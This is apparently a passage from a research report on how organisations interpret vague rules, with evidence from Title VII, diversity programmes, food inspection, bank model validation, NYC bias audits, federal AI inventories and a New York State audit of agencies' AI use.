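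| Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, regulatory learning | Readings scatter at first and then settle where regulators collect and share experience; early checklists produce box-ticking | Readings stay scattered for years despite regular reporting and feedback, or an early checklist improves how institutions use AI |

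## What happened under older vague rules

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred US employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but Congress did not define discrimination. Employers had to work out for themselves which hiring tests and promotion habits were unlawful. Hospitals that must now make "reasonable efforts" against biased software are in a similar position, but researchers have had sixty years to study how employers responded. Privacy law, food hygiene and bank supervision have shorter histories of vague rules, and the last two show how small organisations handle them.

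### How employers came to define discrimination

In Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, regulated organisations come to define an ambiguous law, and courts then adopt their definition. Edelman describes the full sequence in *Working Law* (2016). Internal grievance procedures, which let employees complain of discrimination without going to court, went through every stage.

The sequence starts with an ambiguous statute. According to *Organizations and Law* (2024), a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Edelman's research, two other features of the law leave organisations to decide what compliance means: it regulates procedures, and its enforcement is weak. Enforcement of Title VII was weak at first. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency in charge of it, could not sue employers until 1972.

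Personnel specialists, lawyers and consultants then explain the statute to employers, much as Hill's outside advisers did in community policing. They can gain work by stressing the legal risk and offering a remedy. Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger found in 1992 that professional journals exaggerated the threat of lawsuits over wrongful dismissal. Advisers similarly presented grievance procedures as protection against liability for discrimination.

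Employers then set up the recommended structures, including grievance procedures, equal opportunity offices and written policies, partly because other employers had them. Surviving a legal challenge made a procedure more attractive to copy, whether or not it reduced discrimination.

Managers then reinterpret the law as they run these structures. Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1993) interviewed the people who handled internal complaints and found that they tended to treat discrimination claims as ordinary management problems and aimed to restore smooth working relations. An employee who complained of losing a promotion because of race might get a transfer or a meeting with the supervisor, without anyone deciding whether the supervisor had broken the law.

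In the final stage, courts defer to what organisations have built. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence in some harassment cases, which they could win partly by showing that the employee had unreasonably failed to use a complaint procedure. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, examined 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of structures such as complaint procedures, especially when the plaintiff had little power. Once judges do this, a company has a sound legal reason to copy a procedure even if it resolves nothing. Some courts, however, have held employers liable despite their procedures.

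Edelman's 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, used a national survey of 346 organisations to model how visible signs of compliance, such as anti-discrimination offices and rules, spread in the years after the 1964 Act. The survey supports the claim that employers responded to an unclear law by creating these visible structures. But the existence of an office doesn't show what it achieved, so the survey alone cannot establish that the structures were only symbolic.

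The evidence for the other stages also comes from different sources, with journals used for the professionals' advice, interviews for the managers' reinterpretation and court opinions for the judges' deference. No one followed the same employers through all five stages. Judges might also have deferred more often because procedures had improved, or because weaker cases were reaching court. So the separate tendencies the theory describes are better supported than the links between them.

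### Which structures changed who became a manager

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book, asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), an earlier study of diversity programmes by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, gave part of an answer. They used the annual reports in which larger US private employers must list their staff by race, sex and job category. They then interviewed personnel managers at a sample of these workplaces about seven diversity programmes and when each had begun. The response rate was 67%, and the final data covered 708 workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years each.

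The analysis compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme, which removes the effect of stable differences, such as one company always having been keener on diversity than its rivals. It also adjusted for the year, the size of the workplace, the local labour market and the workplace's other programmes.

The table shows how the odds that a manager came from each group changed after adoption. "None" means no statistically significant change.

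| Programme | Workplaces with it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | None | +4% |
| Diversity committee | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | 39% | None | −7% | None |
| Rating managers on diversity | 19% | +6% | None | −8% |
| Networking programme | 19% | +8% | None | −9% |
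| Mentoring programme | 11% | None | +24% | None |

These are changes in odds, so the number of jobs involved can be small. At the average workplace that set up a diversity committee, black women's share of management jobs would rise from 1.4% to 1.8%, and white women's from 23.0% to 26.2%. In a workplace with 250 managers, that would be one more black woman and eight more white women.

The committees, full-time staff and affirmative action plans all made someone responsible for progress. Kalev and colleagues argue that employees keep to old routines when a new goal is everyone's job and no particular person is responsible for it. Training managers to recognise bias was the most common programme apart from the plans, and it had the worst results. Some programmes worked better where someone was responsible. Mentoring raised the odds for black women only in workplaces that had a plan, a committee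 or dedicated staff, and training had better results for white women in those workplaces than elsewhere.

Diversity committees had the largest effects in the table, even though a sceptic would call such visible structures symbolic. This complicates the idea of box-ticking. Even poor paperwork could do some good. Kalev and colleagues describe Leonard's study of 3,091 federal contractors, which found that almost none met their wildly optimistic hiring goals, but that those who set higher goals changed more. A reviewer who checked only whether contractors had done what they wrote down would have missed this.

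The design can't rule out other causes. A new chief executive might set up a committee and promote more women in the same year, and the committee would appear to have caused the promotions. The study also relied on managers to remember when programmes began, sometimes decades earlier, although the findings held when the researchers used only the years after 1990. The "management" job category includes low-ranking managers, so the study doesn't show who became an executive.

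Outside pressure also mattered. In the same data, the odds for white women rose by about 15% after a discrimination lawsuit, while those for black women and black men rose by under 5%. After a federal compliance review, the odds rose by about 8% for white women and for black men. Kalev and Dobbin (2017), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, explain that a lawsuit makes discrimination expensive, while in a compliance review officials examine a contractor's personnel practices and try to change the routines that could produce discrimination. The agency that ran the reviews could not sue, but it could bar a contractor from government work. Part of the gain may have occurred because companies with poor records attracted more lawsuits and reviews and had more room to improve.

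### The dispute over privacy offices

The US has no general privacy law for companies. For many years the main federal check has been the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Two lines of research on how companies responded to such wording reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), interviewed corporate privacy leaders in the US, Germany, France, Spain and the UK. They found the strongest privacy offices in the US and Germany, where the officers tended to be senior and had a say in business decisions. In France and Spain, privacy staff spent more of their effort meeting regulators' formal requirements. They attributed the American result partly to ambiguity. Companies could not be sure what the FTC would object to next, so they needed someone with enough standing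 to anticipate it. The US also had an active regulator, state laws that forced companies to disclose data breaches, and a professional community that exchanged ideas about good practice.

Ari Waldman's *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) drew on interviews with and observation of engineers, other technologists and lawyers who draft privacy notices. It found that privacy barely figured in product design, and that designers who considered it understood it narrowly. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) applied Edelman's theory directly. In it, Waldman described privacy leads passing their duties to colleagues, law firms and software vendors, until documents and certifications took the place of protecting users.

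Differences between the samples could explain much of the disagreement. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, so these officers' companies probably had better privacy offices than most. That makes the sample useful for learning what a strong office looks like, but not for estimating how common strong offices are. Waldman's engineers and vendors offer a better view of everyday work, though they aren't a random sample of companies either.

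The two studies also define success differently. Bamberger and Mulligan look for a privacy officer with authority and for privacy to be part of how the company manages risk, while Waldman looks for products that collect less data or respect users' expectations. A company with a powerful privacy officer could therefore count as a success in the first study even if its engineers had never met that officer. Waldman presented the 2018 findings as parallel to the earlier ones and asked why the officers' norms had not spread through the companies.

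The one real conflict left is over how far privacy reached inside companies. Bamberger and Mulligan thought the leading officers had got it into business units, whereas Waldman thought it mostly stopped before it reached design. Neither side tested this by recording the strength of each privacy office in the same companies and counting how often its reviews changed or blocked a product. Neither had anything like the yearly workforce reports that Kalev and colleagues used. The country comparison is also weak evidence that open wording caused the strong American offices, because Germany got strong offices too, with a law that required companies to appoint data protection officers and works councils that gave employees a voice.

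### Small food businesses and the inspector

The companies in these studies could afford a privacy officer or a diversity committee. Yapp and Fairman (2006), in *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises*, studied about 80 catering businesses in England and Wales, most of which could afford neither. They read the local authority's compliance records for each business, interviewed the owner and inspected the premises.

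British food law at the time mixed precise rules with an open one. The precise rules required, for example, hot and cold water at washbasins and a maximum of 8°C for chilled food in which harmful bacteria could grow. The open rule, called hazard analysis, required each owner to identify the steps in the business that were critical to food safety and keep adequate procedures for them under review. Many AI rules likewise require institutions to find their own risks and choose their own controls.

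A quarter of the businesses had never heard of hazard analysis. A third of the rest had written a plan, but only half of those had ever reviewed it, so about one business in eight had both written a plan and reviewed it. The regulations did not require a written document, so lacking one was not itself a breach. However, around 42% of owners did not understand what hazard analysis meant or what it required them to do.

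Most owners waited for the inspector to tell them what to do. They saw compliance as finishing the jobs the inspector had listed at the last visit, whereas officials saw it as a continuous process that the owner ran. Some inspectors helped by giving owners a checklist for the hazard analysis. This produced more plans, but it turned the flexible rule back into a prescriptive one, and the owners then regarded the plan as the inspector's. Lipsky's account of officials whose routines become the policy fits these inspectors well.

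Businesses did not always trust the inspectors they relied on. According to Yapp and Fairman, 83% of businesses distrusted the officer or the law enough to decide at some point not to comply. Owners also complained that advice changed between visits. One baker recalled an inspector who wanted fly screens on every window. The baker had not fitted any by the next inspection, but nobody mentioned it.

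Clearer wording would have solved only part of the problem. The 8°C limit was unambiguous, yet one publican preferred to check food with a finger. Only about 20% of owners complained about cost, while 54% were short of time and 62% lacked knowledge. Businesses whose owners had attended a seminar or received an advisory visit had carried out more of the requirements. This suggests that teaching works, although keener owners may have been more likely to sign up.

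### Community banks that did more than the rule asked

Small institutions can also err by doing too much. In 2011 US regulators issued guidance on the statistical models that banks use to approve loans or measure risk. They called for validation, a check that a model works as intended. They described full validation of all models "at some fixed interval" as good practice, but did not specify the interval.

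In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said that people had sometimes read its guidance on validating models as a yearly requirement. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), even small and simple banks had carried out full validations every year, or set up in-house modelling teams, whether or not their risks justified it. The OCC told community banks, those with up to $30 billion in assets, that it did not require annual validation. It also promised not to criticise a bank just for how often it validated its models if the bank had chosen that frequency reasonably.

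This looks like the food businesses' mistake in reverse. It also fits the definition of an informal norm, because some banks treated an interval that no regulator had set as a requirement. But their reading had some basis in the 2011 guidance, which separately asked banks to review each model at least once a year to see whether it still worked and whether past validation was enough. A cautious bank could easily turn that yearly review into a yearly validation.

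The case shows that over-compliance happens, but the evidence is thin and doesn't show that it was common. The OCC did not say how many banks validated too often or estimate what it cost them. It also had a reason to stress the burden, since the bulletin was part of a package that OCC (2025) presented as reducing supervisory burden on community banks. Their trade association had supported the change (ICBA, *OCC announces regulatory relief for community banks*).

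The banks may not have misread anything. The OCC said it would repeat the message to its own examination teams "to ensure consistent messaging", which suggests that some examiners may have been expecting annual validation too. If so, the banks had correctly worked out what their examiners wanted. The bakers and publicans also took their lead from an official, but they thought formal enforcement was rare, and many put off the work. A bank meets its examiner regularly and has more to lose from a bad report. Whether a small institution does too much or too little may depend less on a rule's wording than on how much the institution fears the person who checks.

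Regulators went further in April 2026 and replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC said it would not criticize banks for departing from it. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can act on its own over several steps, although the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them. It therefore does not cover a small bank's chatbot, and it is unclear whether small banks will do less or keep applying the old yearly habit to their chatbots.

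### Which conditions carry over to AI rules

*Let's Talk* (2019), which applies Edelman's theory to financial regulation, identifies three conditions for symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries. The Section 1557 duty on clinical tools meets all three, because its wording is open to interpretation, hospitals don't have to report whether patients are treated more fairly, and law firms already sell advice on it. Local Law 144 only partly meets the second condition, because its audits produce impact ratios.

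The finding about responsibility probably applies to AI rules too. Several of them already give responsibility to a specific post, such as OMB's Chief AI Officers and the Section 1557 coordinators. Evidence from diversity programmes suggests that these posts are more promising than staff training of the kind the EU's AI literacy duty encouraged. However, bias training tried to change attitudes, while AI training mostly teaches skills, which may be easier. The post also has to come with power. The 1971 federal order on affirmative action called for an official with authority, resources and access to top management, and a coordinator who does the job in a few spare hours a week doesn't fit that description.

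A diversity committee could change how its own company promoted people, but a hospital's AI committee usually can't alter the vendor's model. It can change the threshold at which a score triggers action, tell clinicians to ignore the score for some patients, or stop buying the product. Doing any of these takes technical knowledge or a willingness to give up a tool that a department likes.

The role of the courts carries over less well. Title VII gave employees a right to sue, so judges had thousands of chances to accept or reject the structures employers had built. New York State's policy and OMB's memorandum are instructions from one part of a government to another, and judges will rarely have to decide whether an agency's oversight was "suitable". Any deference to symbolic structures under these rules is more likely to come from an auditor or a budget office. Section 1557 is closer to Title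 VII, since patients can bring discrimination claims under it.

Most frontline institutions also lack an inspector for their use of AI. The food businesses had an officer who came into the kitchen, and the community banks had examiners, but nobody routinely visits a clinic to ask about its risk scores or a school to ask how staff check an AI system's output. A small clinic that wants help interpreting the rule will have to ask its vendor or a law firm with a checklist, if it has anyone to ask. New York City's larger enforcement staff could make Local Law 144 an exception, and employers there might then behave more like the banks.

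Kalev and colleagues could compare programmes because American employers had been reporting their workforce in the same categories for three decades. None of the five AI rules has produced a comparable record of the people the tools affect, which is the largest difference for researchers. The AI rules are also less stable. Employers had decades to copy one another's grievance procedures under a statute whose core wording stayed the same, while the EU postponed its oversight duties before they took effect and OMB replaced its memorandum after about a year. Institutions may have to reinterpret the rules before a shared reading has had time to form.

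## What public records show about compliance

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits, and OMB requires federal agencies to publish lists of their AI systems. Anyone can count these documents without asking the institutions, so counts were among the earliest evidence on how institutions respond to AI rules. To calculate a compliance rate, a researcher also has to know how many institutions should have published. When a mandate is vague, that number depends largely on what the institutions themselves decide it covers, and they seldom explain those decisions.

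### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and candidate notices the way a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, about four months after Local Law 144 took effect, the students checked 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and recorded anything that might qualify. The researchers then checked the findings and counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both.

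Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs and may not represent restaurants or shops well. It also includes 124 employers that had no New York City job open at the time. Of the 267 that did, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice, about one in twenty in each case.

These numbers are low, but they are consistent with very different rates of compliance. Suppose the law covered all 18 employers that posted an audit, and let *c* be the share of the 391 employers that it covered. The share of covered employers that posted an audit is then

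18 ÷ (391 × *c*).

If the law covered every employer, the posting rate was 4.6%. If it covered half of them, the rate was about 9%, and if it covered a tenth, 46%. If it covered only the 18 that posted, the rate was 100%.

The employers' websites are not enough to determine the value of *c*, because coverage depends on how much weight each employer gives its software. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for an employer's silence, and the legal significance of these reasons varies greatly.

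| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Only if that reading is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
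| It has an audit and keeps it private to reduce legal risk | Yes |
| It has an audit and sends its notices by email or post | Not by sending the notices that way |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Arguable |

Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. An outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but cannot confirm that it hasn't.

Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, also emailed the employers for the study. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. If the same proportion held across the sample, the law would cover about 45 employers, and the posting rate would be near 40%. But this estimate relies on the employers' own decisions about whether the law covers them, and those decisions are what is in doubt. The answers as reported also don't separate employers that had no tool from those that had decided their tool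 didn't count.

Two of the employers that replied sent audits the students had missed. If one in thirteen of the employers that did not reply also had one, the sample would contain nearly thirty more audits, which is more than the students found. That estimate is probably too high, because an employer with an audit to show had a good reason to reply.

The published results suggest that some employers withhold unfavorable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold US regulators have long used as a rough test for discrimination. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said many tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

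An employer can have a financial reason not to publish its ratio. The city's fines for a violation could reach about $547,500 over a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a federal discrimination case that costs the employer much more. An employer that stays silent for this reason understands the law and has chosen to break it, so vague wording did not cause its silence. The wording still protects the employer, because outsiders cannot distinguish it from an employer that has no tool.

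A few employers published their reading of the law. One posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its kind of tool. Others told candidates that they did not rely solely on automated tools, apparently thinking that this exempted them. It does not, because sole reliance is only one of the three situations the law covers.

### Federal inventories in 2022

For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched public sources in late 2022 for evidence that the federal government had carried out 45 requirements in two executive orders and one statute on AI. They could verify fewer than 40% of them. In their detailed count, the verified share was lower, at about 27%. Another 16% had clearly been missed, and they could not judge 58% from public sources.

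One of the orders required agencies to publish an AI use case inventory, a list of the AI systems they use. Of the 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the order might have covered, 168 (76%) had no inventory. Some may have used no AI, and the order did not specify whether such agencies had to file one. Lawrence and colleagues therefore looked at narrower groups. Among the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees, 62% had no inventory. Among the 49 agencies that an earlier study for the government had found using AI, 23 (47%) had no inventory.

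The failure rate is therefore about three-quarters or just under half, depending on the denominator. The lower figure is the better estimate of non-compliance because it leaves out agencies that may have had nothing to report. Even by that estimate, many agencies with AI had not published a list six months or more after the March 2022 deadline.

Some of the published inventories were wrong. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no relevant uses, although the earlier study had recorded at least one. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) omitted its facial recognition system for travellers. The omission is more likely due to poor coordination or a narrow reading of the order than to concealment, because CBP described the same system on a public website and in six published privacy assessments.

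Lawrence and colleagues blamed noncompliance on a shortage of expertise and leadership, which ambiguous instructions made worse. Their data cannot show how much each contributed. However, several agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after the researchers released their findings in December 2022, which suggests that some had been able to comply earlier but hadn't made it a priority.

Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies should include a use when in doubt, and an agency without AI must post a notice saying so. Outside defence and intelligence, an agency that posts nothing is now clearly in breach. In other countries' public registers, including the United Kingdom's, a department's absence could mean that it has no AI to report or that it has not complied. A growing number of records could mean that more departments are complying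 or just that they are using more AI, unless departments with nothing to report have to declare it.

### After the April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply its minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked the agencies' inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

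The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) completed all nine risk-management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps review colonoscopy results. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. OMB's form consists mostly of multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has tested the system and whether an affected person can appeal, so a completed form shows that someone answered the questions but little about the quality of the testing. If VA staff really stopped using the four withdrawn tools, that is better evidence that the agency did more than fill in forms.

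Other inventories had gaps or contradicted what agencies told the reporters. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocol as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The General Services Administration, which runs buildings, purchasing and shared technology for the government, did not sort the uses in its inventory by risk.

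The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA) listed no high-impact uses. That may well be right for the National Science Foundation, which mainly funds research. The SBA's inspector general later judged an unlisted fraud-detection pilot to be high-impact, but managers disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

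The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted an update nor answered FedScoop's questions. They may have been applying the practices without reporting it. The Justice Department had been fairly open before the deadline. It described its inventory as incomplete, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment. An agency that reports unfinished safeguards looks worse in a simple count than one that labels nothing high-impact, even if the agency reporting them has read the memorandum more honestly.

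Agencies' high-impact labels are hard to reconcile. The Department of Labor listed one high-impact use, a program that removes personal information from documents. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided that a tool supplying deportation officers with addresses was not high-impact. The tools do different jobs, so this isn't strictly a case of agencies treating comparable tools differently, but it is difficult to think of a reading of "principal basis" that covers the first and excludes the second.

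### Honest corrections and convenient ones

In its April inventory, the Department of Energy changed the labels on two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with an AI records-management system. The new labels exempted these systems from the minimum practices. They also reduced what the public could see, because OMB asks the nine risk questions only about deployed uses that the agency calls high-impact.

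These changes could be honest corrections. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a general office assistant, and OMB's list of common uses that agencies may report collectively includes drafting documents and summarising long reports. Someone at Oak Ridge may have chosen the stricter label out of caution, and a colleague may have corrected it. Early versions of these inventories do contain mistakes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found two that included uses the agencies later decided were not AI.

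An agency can also relabel a system to avoid a requirement. It might realise in March that it cannot finish an impact assessment by April, and decide that the system never needed one. The published entry would look the same as it would after a genuine correction. Readers can't tell from the product's name whether the system is high-impact, because OMB's definition depends on the use. An office assistant that drafts emails is not high-impact, but the same assistant could be if officials rely on it to decide who gets a grant.

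DHS offers more evidence because it published more labels and some of its reasons. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the DHS inventory in January had 51 high-impact uses, 108 that were not high-impact, and 46 that were "presumed high-impact but determined not". DHS officials had exempted those 46 uses, which were on OMB's presumed list, and kept only slightly more under the safeguards. Across the government, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a third-party database, lists 110 exempted uses and 445 high-impact ones, a ratio of about one to four. DHS does a lot of law enforcement and border control, which OMB's list covers. That explains why so many of its uses were presumed high-impact, but not why officials exempted them so often.

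For most of the 46, DHS's reason was that the tool only supported a decision. One example is the tool for deportation officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). DHS argued that its outputs were "limited to normalized address data" and were not a principal basis for any significant action. But what matters is whether officers go to an address because the tool supplied it, not the format of the output. Under OMB's memorandum, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision.

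DHS revised its inventory in July, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS downgraded a tool that helps officers search visa records and detect fraud through facial recognition. DHS said the tool worked as an advanced search function and was not a principal basis for any decision. Readers may disagree, but the explanation lets them ask how officers use the search results.

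CBP, part of DHS, downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the risk entries it had already filled in from the current inventory. If CBP had really done the work, the downgrade saved it little effort, which counts somewhat against the idea that it was avoiding the requirements. But the downgrade did release CBP from the duty to keep monitoring the tool. A reader would need the older version of the inventory to see how much CBP had finished.

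An agency can also exempt a tool from OMB's minimum practices by reclassifying it as a pilot, but only if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified it. ICE moved a licence-plate tool that had been in operation since September 2025 back to pilot status and deleted safeguard entries that had all been marked "in-progress". By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration, also part of DHS, reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and published information about its safeguards, although it marked the appeal process as not applicable.

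OMB's rules already require some of the evidence needed to tell whether an agency is correcting a mistaken label or avoiding the requirements, since officials must justify in writing any exemption for a use on the list of those presumed to be high-impact. But an office assistant is probably not on that list, so the Energy Department may not have had to explain the Oak Ridge case. Inventory entries don't help much. *AI Use by the US Government* (2026), an article on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, notes that descriptions are typically a sentence long and that agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently.

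A useful record would keep the old label beside the new one, with dates, and name the decision that the tool's output feeds into. It would show whether the tool, its use, or officials' reading of the definition had changed, and the state of the safeguards on the day of the change. For tools that supposedly only support a decision, the best evidence would be how often staff disagree with the output and how long they spend on a case before agreeing with it. Agencies could publish some of this easily. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) already gives the dates of its first release and later revisions, so a reader who kept the February file can compare it with the newer ones.

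With such records from many agencies, a researcher could check whether downgrades were concentrated among tools with unfinished safeguards shortly before the deadline. That pattern would suggest that agencies downgraded tools to avoid the requirements, but it would not prove it, because staff who thought from the start that a tool was mislabelled would also have been slow to write an impact assessment for it.

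Labels can also change because a central body has offered its reading. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal personnel policy, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). ICE had labelled its résumé-screening tool high-impact in January and retired it by July. An agency that shared ICE's cautious reading could now drop the label and cite the August advice. If agencies did this, they would converge on a looser reading, although hiring is still on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

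### Four agencies' plans

Before the deadline, agencies also had to publish plans for complying with OMB's memorandum. Most published theirs in September and October 2025. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, compares the plans of four agencies.

| Agency | How it identifies high-impact AI | How it handles waivers |
|---|---|---|
| DHS | Its own framework for judging which systems are high-risk | Written risk assessment and yearly re-evaluation; existing waivers undisclosed |
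| GSA | A specialist AI safety team reviews possible cases | Request to the Chief AI Officer and a senior board; existing waivers undisclosed |
| Labor | A form that records the risks and assigns a category | No separate process; expects none |
| Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency | A governance body that was still developing its procedure | Policy still in development; expects none |

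Langevin accepts that agencies should judge risks differently, because a clinical tool can do different harm from a policing tool. But Langevin objects to differences in procedure that come from agencies' resources rather than their work. Langevin expects agencies with more technical staff to build sound procedures while small agencies struggle to set up the basics.

The offender supervision agency fits this prediction. Its forecast of no waivers deserves little weight, because it can hardly know whether it will need one before it has worked out how to identify high-impact AI. The larger agencies fit less well. GSA had a safety team, yet its published inventory did not label any use as either high-impact or not. DHS had one of the most developed arrangements on paper, but it missed the April deadline and explained one downgrade but not another. Labor relied on a form and had an updated inventory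 online soon after the deadline.

Capacity may still matter, since DHS had more than 50 high-impact uses spread over several bureaus, while Labor had one. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the DHS inventory showed "the variability in who's filling these out". Offices within a department can therefore interpret the same framework differently, which a comparison of department plans would miss. Langevin also picked the four agencies as a snapshot, so they cannot show how common any of these arrangements is.

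### Developers who think the EU law doesn't cover them

Organisations mostly disclose their decisions about whether a rule applies to them when someone asks. Employers in New York explained theirs in reply to an email, and DHS recorded its exemptions because OMB's form has a category for them. A study of the EU AI Act found that very few organisations volunteer a public statement that a rule does not apply to them.

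*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) examined more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, datasets and demonstration apps. Owners write these pages for their uploads, and the study covered them as of September 2026. Only 1,394 pages, or 0.033%, mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way, and nine of those stated that the Act or part of it did not apply.

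The 0.033% is even harder to interpret than the 4.6% in New York. Many uploads may have no duties under the Act, and free open-source models are partly exempt from its documentation rules. The count also covered only English pages that named the Act, so it would have missed owners who complied without mentioning it.

The nine refusals are too few to show how developers in general read the Act, but they do show some of the reasoning. One owner argued that a model was not "general-purpose", a category with its own documentation duties, because its training had used less computation than the Act's threshold of 10²³ operations. The Act's definition of general-purpose models has no such threshold; the figure comes from non-binding European Commission guidelines. One case cannot show whether other developers also mistake this guidance for law. Even a model outside this category can bring duties,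 depending on how someone uses it.

Far more pages, 1,129 of 1,394, contained a statement about compliance or who was responsible for it. Most of these statements were a sentence or a short paragraph, and they rarely explained how the owner had complied. Some made the model's users responsible for compliance. A school or council that builds a service on such a model could find that its supplier's only guidance on the Act is a sentence making the school or council responsible.

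## What official auditors found inside agencies

A reader of a public AI inventory can see that a tool is missing but usually can't learn why. Government auditors can ask the officials who left it out. They can also read the contract to see what the vendor promised, and check whether staff training covered errors and bias. Audits can therefore uncover unpublished decisions about which tools a mandate covers, although auditors examine only a few organisations at a time.

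### Four New York agencies under one policy

In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how four state agencies used AI. All four were subject to the state's January 2024 AI policy. *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second* (2025), a post on the blog New York Public Personnel Law, reproduces the findings. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2024, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The policy was therefore only about ten months old when the audit period ended, which may explain some of the gaps it found.

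| Agency | System | Was it AI under the policy? | Agency's own AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor Vehicles | Facial recognition to catch licence fraud | Agency said no; auditors said yes | Policies, a governance committee and its own definition of AI |
| Office for the Aging | Voice-activated companion for older people | Agency was unsure; auditors said yes | None |
| Corrections and Community Supervision | Software that monitors prisoners' phone calls | Auditors treated it as AI | None |
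| Transportation | A vendor's product that uses AI for other clients | Vendor said no; auditors could not tell | None; a working group had met since June 2024 |

Of the four agencies, Motor Vehicles had "probably the best program that we saw", deputy comptroller Tina Kim said in CBS6's *Comptroller*, a local television report. But the department wrote its own definition of AI, decided that facial recognition fell outside it, and exempted the software from its AI controls. It did so without consulting the state's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS), which wrote the policy. The state's definition explicitly includes systems that gather information from digital images and make recommendations based on it.

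Sensemaking is one possible explanation for this decision. The department had used facial recognition against fraud for more than a decade, so staff may not have thought of it as AI when the policy arrived. Convenience is another, since the exemption spared the department from reviewing a system it already relied on. The audit records the exemption and the department's stated reason but can't show which of these explanations is right. Vague wording doesn't explain the decision well, because the state's definition was clear on the point, and neither does a general shortage of capacity.

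The department accepted the recommendations but generally disagreed with the findings. It maintained that facial recognition was not AI and objected to the criticism of its testing. The auditors had reported that none of the four agencies periodically reviewed its AI systems for accuracy, reliability and bias, and that only Motor Vehicles had a policy requiring such reviews. The department replied that it had documented procedures for training, testing and monitoring a different system, Document AI. Both statements could be true, because an agency can have a testing procedure for one system without regularly reviewing all of them.

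The Office for the Aging told the auditors that it had at first not known about the state policy, and that the policy did not apply to its device. In Pressman and Wildavsky's chain of decisions, the office failed at the first step, which was noticing the rule.

The office's device starts conversations with older people who live with loneliness and remembers what they say. The policy required the office to provide human oversight, but the devices went directly to users, so the only person overseeing each one was the person talking to it. Officials said the quality of the conversations was open to interpretation because it depended on each user's experience. They considered the vendor responsible for accurate and appropriate responses. The auditors found no such duty in the contract, and the office did not check the responses.

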